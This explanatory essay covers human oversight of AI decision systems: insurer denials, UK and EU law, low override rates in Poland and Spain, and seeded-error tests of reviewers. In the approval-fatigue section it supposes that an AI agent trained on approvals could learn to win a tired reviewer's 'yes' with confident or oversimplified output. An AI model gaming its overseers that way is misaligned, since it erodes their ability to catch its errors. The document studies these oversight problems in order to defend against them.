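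This standard is more demanding than the ICO's criteria. Seeing a recommendation first influences even experts, so an organisation that took the standard literally might have to give reviewers the file without the score. Crick, a government department's chief scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act in the time available.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also finds that AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to identify risks. In its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee recommends a dedicated AI law, a single independent regulator and prior approval of high-risk systems. Under parliamentary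 procedure, the government had two months to reply to these recommendations, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026).

### Who decides when an insurer refuses care?

American health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before paying for it. In November 2023, patients' families sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool that uses comparisons with past cases to forecast how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, privately run versions of the US government's health insurance for older people.

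The complaint in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* alleges that the company used forecasts from a tool called nH Predict, in place of doctors' judgment, to stop paying for nursing care, and that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the forecast. For a 20-day forecast, staff could then vary the stay by less than five hours. UnitedHealth denies using the tool to make coverage decisions and says it helps staff and families plan a patient's care.

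The lawsuit's best-known figure, an alleged error rate of 90%, is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, patients would appeal about 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18. Nobody would review the other 9,980. If every reversal corrected a real error, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to nearly 100%. Patients probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the true rate is likely below 90%. Still, a review process that corrects 18 in 10,000 denials offers patients little protection.

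In February 2025 the federal court in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims but allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue. These two claims rest on the insurer's plan documents, which stated that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The court did not decide whether the allegations are true. The case then moved into discovery, where the plaintiffs can seek internal records. The most useful records would show how often staff departed from the forecast and what happened to those who did.

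#### California's SB 1120

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, to decide that care is not medically necessary. AI may not deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. Insurers may use AI in their reviews, but the tool must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances and may not rely solely on group data. Insurers must also review the tool's performance periodically and let regulators inspect the tool.

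The restriction is well targeted because it covers denials, the decisions most likely to hurt patients. A mistaken denial can leave someone without treatment. Insurers can still let software approve routine requests immediately, and they lose money if an approval is mistaken.

But a licensed doctor may still lack the time to read each case. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of about 300,000 denials prepared by software. Cigna disputed the report. SB 1120 requires the clinician to consider the patient's records and the treating doctor's recommendation, so a regulator could use an insurer's logs to show a breach. For example, if the logs show that a physician signed 400 denials in an eight-hour day, she spent an average of at most 72 seconds on each.

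California's law would not have helped the UnitedHealth plaintiffs even if they had lived there, because federal rules largely override state ones for Medicare Advantage. Those rules also require insurers to consider each patient's circumstances and to have a qualified professional review denials.

### Green's case against oversight mandates

Ben Green thinks rules like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed that people must keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be meaningful.

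According to Green, human oversight policies share two flaws. First, people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. They follow bad advice and override good advice, and explanations do little to help. Second, the promise of oversight makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt. Green argues that if a city doesn't trust a tool to decide alone, it should improve the tool or stop using it.

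Green's best example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and those changes raise the same concerns about accuracy and fairness that led the court to insist on judicial discretion.

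Human oversight also lets leaders blame the overseers when a system fails. After a false facial recognition match led to a Black man's wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and commanding officer. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have checked the match, but their superiors had decided to give them such an unreliable system.

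#### Justify it first

Green proposes moving the main safeguard to the decision to adopt an algorithm. Before using one in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to publish a report, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it.

The first question is whether the algorithm should be used in the decision at all. Some uses would be banned outright. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in tests. A trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that need little discretion. People should decide without the algorithm when the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. They should also do so in mixed cases, unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

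The second question is whether the proposed human oversight works. The agency would test the tool in a laboratory, first with ordinary people and then with the professionals who would use it. It would continue to monitor them after adoption.

Britain's 2020 exam results show why the power to refuse matters. With exams cancelled, the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. A teacher reviewing one student's grade could not have fixed a fault in the national method.

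Green's first claim is too sweeping. Allegheny's call screeners caught many wrong scores, as Green acknowledges, and two later trials found that children did better when child-welfare staff had a risk score. Green's proposal still holds, because it doesn't depend on oversight always failing. An agency can't tell from the general literature whether its own staff will resemble the call screeners or the bail judges, so it has to test them.

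Delay is a bigger difficulty, because if a tool that prevents injuries to children takes two years to test and approve, some children will be hurt in the meantime. Laboratory tests may also be poor predictors of how people behave under a real workload. An agency could reduce both problems by seeking approval for a randomised pilot like those some child-welfare agencies have run. Half the cases would get the benefit immediately, and the evidence would come from real decisions.

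The AI Act requires providers to assess and test high-risk systems before selling them. But it does not clearly require anyone to test whether, for example, a particular bank's officers can oversee such a system. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that this kind of testing could be the gold standard, though they doubt that lawmakers would require it for every high-risk system because of the cost.

### The case for keeping the mandates

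Oversight rules have purposes besides accuracy. Someone a bank has turned down may want to explain a circumstance the form left out, and a person can listen and ask questions. Crootof and colleagues, cited by Crick, point out that people in automated processes can also justify decisions, answer for them or deliberately slow them down. Laux and Ruschemeier think the AI Act's focus on automation bias may reflect a choice to tolerate some human mistakes in order to keep machines from taking over decisions.

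These goals are reasonable, but each needs its own arrangement. An officer has to see the applicant's explanation to respond to it, and shouldn't be held responsible for an outcome they can't change. *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) adds that good oversight also depends on relationships with colleagues, developers and the people affected, which Article 14 largely omits.

The most practical defence of oversight laws is that a legal duty lets a regulator check whether an organisation's account of its own practice is true. The ICO examined how employers use automated recruitment tools, and its *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers said the tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose the candidates themselves. The evidence indicated that in practice employers were making solely automated decisions.

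In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool rates job candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though the successful candidates got a proper human review.

Employers now have to review every candidate properly or provide the safeguards for automated decisions. The ICO could demand either one only because the law has a test of meaningful involvement. In a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff that the ICO cites, 37% said they automated rejections entirely. The survey came from a company that sells background checks, so the exact figure may be unreliable.

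The ICO's findings show poor compliance, and its impact assessment (ICO, 2026) also refers to inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement. The findings do not show whether candidates fare better where employers comply. The AI Act can't provide evidence on this until its oversight duties apply. In *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody has explained exactly how companies should comply or how anyone will enforce the rules.

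California could measure the effect of SB 1120 sooner. It could draw random samples of denials from before and after January 2025, remove the dates and have independent doctors judge whether each denial was justified. About 900 cases from each period would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of unjustified denials from 20% to 15%. A matching sample from a state without such a law would help separate the law's effect from other changes in the industry. Because the samples would include patients who never appealed, the results would avoid the selection bias in the 90% figure from the UnitedHealth case.

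## How can an institution detect growing delegation?

A bank can comply with every oversight law when it introduces an AI advisor and still drift into over-delegation. Suppose ten loan officers check every recommendation in the first year and find few mistakes. Their manager reasonably lets them skim the small loans. The next year, four officers leave and the bank doesn't replace them, because the others are keeping up. Another department starts using the advisor's scores to set credit-card limits, a use nobody has tested. Finally, the bank lets each recommendation take effect if no officer responds within 24 hours, in order to clear a backlog.

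An AI advisor's output can come to settle most cases without anyone having proposed that it should. This happens through a series of changes to staffing, scheduling or software, each of which looks safe because the results so far have been good.

Those good results can be misleading. If the AI makes 10,000 recommendations a month and 200 are wrong, officers who check every file and catch 60% of the errors will report 120. If they check only a quarter of the files with the same care, they will report about 30. The AI is no better, but reported errors have fallen by 75%, and a manager could take that as a reason to cut the checks again. The bank should divide the errors found by the number of files that officers properly checked, which gives 1.2% in both cases.

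### Approval fatigue

AI agents can speed up this drift because they ask for permission so often. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. The person is usually trying to finish her own work with the agent while also judging whether each step is accurate and safe, and the agent produces plans, actions and text faster than she can read them.

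People cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

This is a position paper, not an experiment. Its bleakest claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer", depends partly on unsettled evidence about skill loss. But approval fatigue can occur without any loss of skill. If a payments clerk receives 300 requests a day and one is harmful, she can approve them all unread and be right 299 times.

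Her approvals could also make the agent harder to oversee. If developers treat approval as a sign of success when they train the next version, they reward whatever gets a tired person to click "yes", such as a confident summary or an oversimplified plan. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility but do not demonstrate it.

One remedy is to ask for approval less often. An institution can specify what the agent may do without asking, and have it finish a logical unit of work before showing all the changes together. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for signs that reviewers have stopped reviewing:

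- They spend less time on each request but approve just as many, or they spend no longer on complicated requests than on simple ones.
- They disagree with the agent less often as time passes or as the work gets harder.
- They no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise.
- The agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as they tire.

The last two signs are new proposals from the paper. All four can have innocent explanations, since practice makes people faster and they have less to dispute when the agent improves. The signs therefore don't prove neglect, but an institution should test its reviewers when it sees them.

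This monitoring is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers may be tempted to use the data to rate employees. Staff who know that short reviews count against them can leave each file open longer.

### Low override rates in Poland and Spain

Many institutions already record how often staff reject AI recommendations, but this override rate can fall either because the AI has improved or because reviewers are catching a smaller share of its errors. For example, if an AI is wrong 5% of the time, and reviewers reject 60% of its wrong recommendations and 2% of its correct ones, they override 4.9% of all recommendations. If developers cut the AI's error rate to 1%, the override rate falls to 2.6%. It would also fall to 2.6% if the AI stayed the same and reviewers caught only 14% of its errors.

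Two European governments are standard examples of very low override rates. Polish job centres used a scoring tool from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) shows that the tool was a simple points system with no machine learning. It used 24 questions, with each answer worth 0 to 8 points, and anyone who scored more than 59 went into the third group. In practice, that group lost access to most training and job subsidies, which may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year.

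The score was meant as advice, and clerks could refuse it. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. They accepted the score mostly because they lacked time to consider cases in detail, but also because they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. This was not due to confidence in the tool, since in a government evaluation 44% of job centres called it useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed.

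The Polish figure may also understate the clerks' influence. They matched people's spoken answers to a list of fixed options, so they could influence the score before the system produced it. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that staff sometimes adjusted the profile to meet the unemployed person's expectations, while for many other staff the computer was the "ultimate decision maker". An average across all the job centres doesn't reveal either practice.

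Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. A police officer fills in a form with the woman, and the risk level determines how the police protect her, from occasional checks to guarding her home. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk* reports that officers keep the automatic score in 95% of cases. Sanz Gallardo (2026) credits Eticas with this figure in *AI that suggests solutions*.

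AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) attributes the 95% figure to a 2014 study, so the later reports are probably repeating one finding. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that Spain changed the scoring in 2019 and announced a major overhaul in January 2025. The new version drops the "no risk" category and requires officers to collect more context, according to Sanz Gallardo. The 95% figure therefore can't be used to describe what officers do now. Outsiders would struggle to update it, because the interior ministry has rarely given academics access to the data, according to BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*.

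Even in 2014, the figure did not show how often officers set aside their own judgment. They had supplied the answers on the form, so the score may often have matched what they already thought. The tool still left room for correction. In 2017, VioGén's own researchers estimated its AUC, a measure of accuracy, at between 0.66 and 0.80. This means the tool would score a woman whose partner attacked her again higher than a woman whose partner did not about 66% to 80% of the time.

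A police override rate also doesn't show how much others, such as judges, rely on the score afterwards. In 2018 a woman in Castellón reported threats by her husband, some of which she had recorded, and the police assessed the risk as low. A judge relied partly on that assessment in refusing her request to stop him from seeing their two young daughters. Seven months later the father killed both girls.

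#### From one institution to a whole society

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that as AI replaces people in economic, cultural and political roles, institutions could slowly stop serving human interests, until the change is effectively irreversible. They call this larger-scale form of creeping delegation gradual disempowerment, and argue that it could happen without a sudden takeover.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario includes only feedback that makes the trend worse, and leaves out conflict and people's ability to organise against a technology they dislike. Events in Poland give the objection some support. Campaigners went to court to obtain the scoring rules, the Human Rights Commissioner challenged the tool, and in 2018 the Constitutional Court found that the government had breached the constitution by setting the scope of the data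 instead of leaving that to parliament.

But the tool remained in use for about five years, and the clerks who saw it fail every day rarely used their power to refuse its results. Outside resistance may come too late for the people already affected, so an institution needs its own way to notice the problem.

### Three records for each decision

An institution can learn much more from overrides if it records the reviewer's initial answer, the AI's advice and the final answer. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues) uses these records to sort yes-or-no decisions into eight patterns, according to whether each of the three was right. The table applies the patterns to two invented teams that each review 1,000 recommendations from an AI that is right 95% of the time.

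| Initial answer | AI advice | Final answer | What happened | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Agreement on the right answer | 800 | 800 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Abandoned a shared right answer | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct override | 30 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Harmful switch | 10 | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Beneficial switch | 140 | 118 |
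| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Mistaken override | 10 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Corrected a shared error | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Shared error | 10 | 10 |

Each team overrides 40 recommendations, or 4%, and each was right 84% of the time before seeing the advice. But Team A's final decisions are right in 97% of cases and Team B's in only 92.6%, which is worse than the AI alone.

Three measures show the difference:

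- **Harmful switches** replace a right answer with the AI's wrong one. When a reviewer was right and the AI was wrong, Team A switched in 10 of 40 cases and Team B in 32 of 40.
- **Beneficial switches** replace a wrong answer with the AI's right one. Team A made 140 of a possible 150, and Team B made 118.
- **Override precision** is the share of overrides that were right. It is 30 of 40, or 75%, for Team A and 8 of 40, or 20%, for Team B.

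In a yes-or-no decision, overrides improve accuracy exactly when their precision, the share that are right, is above 50%, because each right one fixes an error and each wrong one creates an error. But a passive reviewer who overrides the AI once a year and is right has a precision of 100%, so the bank also has to count harmful switches, where she gives up a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one.

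How often clinicians agree with an AI reveals little about how often its advice changes their answers. Campagner and colleagues analysed four medical studies in which clinicians answered before and after seeing an AI's advice. Final answers matched the AI's 71% of the time when radiologists read knee MRI scans and 72% when orthopaedic doctors looked for spinal fractures on X-rays. But the radiologists had changed only 6% of their answers, while the orthopaedic doctors had changed 24%.

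Based on the published figures, advice changed about 17 of every 100 X-ray answers from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. For the MRI scans, the numbers were about 3.5 and 2.5. The X-ray study had only seven doctors and 12 images, so its exact rates are uncertain, but the difference between the X-ray and MRI results is large.

Campagner and colleagues also propose a single score for "appropriate influence", which is harder to use. It came out negative for the X-ray study even though the advice had halved the odds of an error. One reason is that when a doctor and the AI are both right, the case earns credit in the underlying count only if the doctor also becomes more confident, so a doctor who was already sure and right lowers the score. An institution would do better to report the switches and overrides separately.

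If staff normally see the AI's advice first, the bank can have them answer before seeing it in a random 5% of cases. The bank also has to find out which answers were right, but defaults take years to appear, and rejected applicants have no loan to default on. Two experts could instead decide the right answer for a random sample of cases. The sample should include some where the officer and the AI agreed, because reviewing only disagreements would miss the errors they share.

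### Seeded errors

An institution can get cases with known answers more quickly by planting wrong recommendations, called seeded errors, and removing them before they can do harm. Airports have long used the same idea in baggage screening. Software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag, then displays a message telling the screener it was a test. Real weapons are so rare that, without these tests, an airport could take a long time to learn that a screener was missing them.

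Mitchell and colleagues recommend such tests, which they call canaries, for people who oversee AI agents. They suggest testing the agent too, for example by asking it to summarise a deliberately deleted file and checking whether it reports that it can't.

The bank's seeded errors should resemble the AI's real mistakes, including applications that it wrongly marks as safe. An application from a 200-year-old borrower would show only that the officers were awake. The bank also needs several safeguards:

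- **Automatic removal.** The software blocks every seeded case from going any further, whatever the reviewer decides, and a second employee confirms that it did.
- **Invented applicants.** A test should not delay or alter a real person's application. In a hospital, tests should stop when staff are dealing with an emergency.
- **Notice.** Staff know that the bank runs tests, but not when.
- **Separate data.** The bank keeps the invented cases out of its lending statistics and out of any data used to train the AI.
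- **No individual penalties.** Managers use the results to judge the review process. Otherwise staff may learn to spot the tests, or reject anything that looks slightly odd.

#### When reviewers catch 12 of 40

Suppose the bank plants 40 errors among a month's 10,000 recommendations and its six officers catch 12. Their catch rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 45%. The bank had assumed a rate of 80% when it approved the system. The sample is small, but even at the top of the range, officers would be missing more than half of the errors.

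If the AI is wrong on 2% of real applications, it makes 200 mistakes a month. At the assumed rate, 40 would get past the officers. At the measured rate, about 140 do, and the plausible range is roughly 110 to 165. The bank should respond in this order:

1. **Reduce the AI's authority at once.** No recommendation takes effect by default, and large loans go to a second officer who hasn't seen the AI's advice.
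2. **Look for past harm.** Officers recheck a random sample of recent cases. If 140 errors a month are getting through, a sample of 300 should contain about four. They should also recheck every large loan, where an error costs most.
3. **Find the cause.** The bank compares the missed errors by type, time of day and time spent on the file. If officers missed them in the last hour of long shifts, it should shorten the shifts. If they missed mostly errors about irregular income, it should show them the bank statements.
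4. **Test again.** Another 40 seeded errors would have nearly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 30% to 60%. If the rate stays low, the bank should stop counting its officers as a safeguard and either restrict the AI to loans where its own tested accuracy is good enough or withdraw it.

The bank should not use this test to find its worst officer, because each officer saw only six or seven seeded errors. Even if all six officers had the same 30% catch rate, there would be about a 45% chance that at least one of them caught none.

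Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed canaries could trigger a break, a rotation to other work or retraining. These measures would help a tired or badly trained reviewer, but not one who has two minutes to read a forty-page file.

The catch rate also doesn't measure how often officers reject correct recommendations. Someone who rejected everything would catch all 40 errors. If 2% of recommendations are wrong and officers catch 30% of those errors, they improve yes-or-no decisions only if they reject fewer than about 0.6% of the correct recommendations, so the bank has to measure both rates.

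### Rules that act on the measurements

A bad test result changes little if nobody has to respond to it. The table lists seven rules that would require a response, with the basis for each. Researchers have tested some of the tools behind these rules more directly than the rules themselves. Many medical experiments have used planted errors to reveal missed mistakes, and trials of human-first review have had mixed results. Using a catch rate to decide how much authority an AI keeps is still a proposal.

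| Rule | What it means at the bank | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Register of delegated decisions | A list of every decision that AI advice influences, and who is supposed to make it | Proposal that extends the model inventories banks already keep |
| Sign-off for each expansion | A named executive approves any change that gives the advice more influence | Proposal. Independent approval cut defaults at a German mortgage lender, but the reviewers there were judging loans |
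| Expiry dates | Permission to rely on the AI ends after a year unless someone renews it | Proposal |
| Protected dissent | No penalty for a reasoned override that turns out to be wrong, and a way to raise concerns outside the line of management | Proposal. The Polish clerks' fears show the need for it, not that it works |
| Incident reports | Staff report harmful advice and near misses, and someone must answer | Established practice in aviation |
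| Tested fallback | Staff regularly work for a day without the AI | Proposal. Studies of pilots and doctors show that unaided testing is practical |
| Authority to withdraw | A named person can suspend the system without first proving what went wrong | Trading firms must already be able to cancel their orders at once |

Unlike a model inventory, the **register** lists decisions, because one model can influence many of them. The credit-card department in the first example used an approved model, so an inventory might show nothing new, but a register would show a new decision with no supporting test. Each entry should state how long reviewers have, what happens if nobody responds, who else receives the score and how reviewers did in the last seeded test. An entry for Spain's VioGén would have had to list the judges as recipients of the score.

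**Sign-off** should cover changes to staffing and rules as well as to software. When the bank left four officers' jobs unfilled, it gave the AI more real authority without changing the model. A shorter time limit, a higher loan ceiling or a new rule that silence counts as approval would do the same. The executive who signs should not be the one whose budget benefits from the change, just as banks want effective challenge to come from independent reviewers.

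**Expiry dates** end a delegation unless somebody makes the case for renewing it, so ending it no longer depends on objections from the people best placed to object, who are busy or afraid. Renewal could easily become another rubber stamp, especially if the bank no longer has enough staff to manage without the AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that oversight rules should demand a "demonstrated ability to override the system", and a recent seeded test would be a reasonable way to demonstrate it. The executive would then have to consider the test result, 12 out of 40, when renewing.

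A **tested fallback** also measures how dependent the bank has become on the AI. Suppose the bank receives 500 applications a day and its six remaining officers each need half an hour to decide one unaided. In an eight-hour day they can decide 96, or 19%. The original ten could have decided 160, or 32%. The bank can track this percentage every quarter without testing anybody, and it falls each time an officer's job is left unfilled. If it is too low to cover even the urgent cases, nobody can safely switch the AI off, and the bank should hire people or agree in advance which applications will wait.

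The person with authority to withdraw the system needs a threshold that the bank set before seeing the results, so that poor results are harder to explain away. For example, the bank might suspend default approvals whenever the upper bound of the confidence interval for the catch rate is below 50%. With 12 of 40 caught, the upper bound is 45%, so the suspension would start that day, and anyone who wanted to lift it would have to show that the officers had improved.
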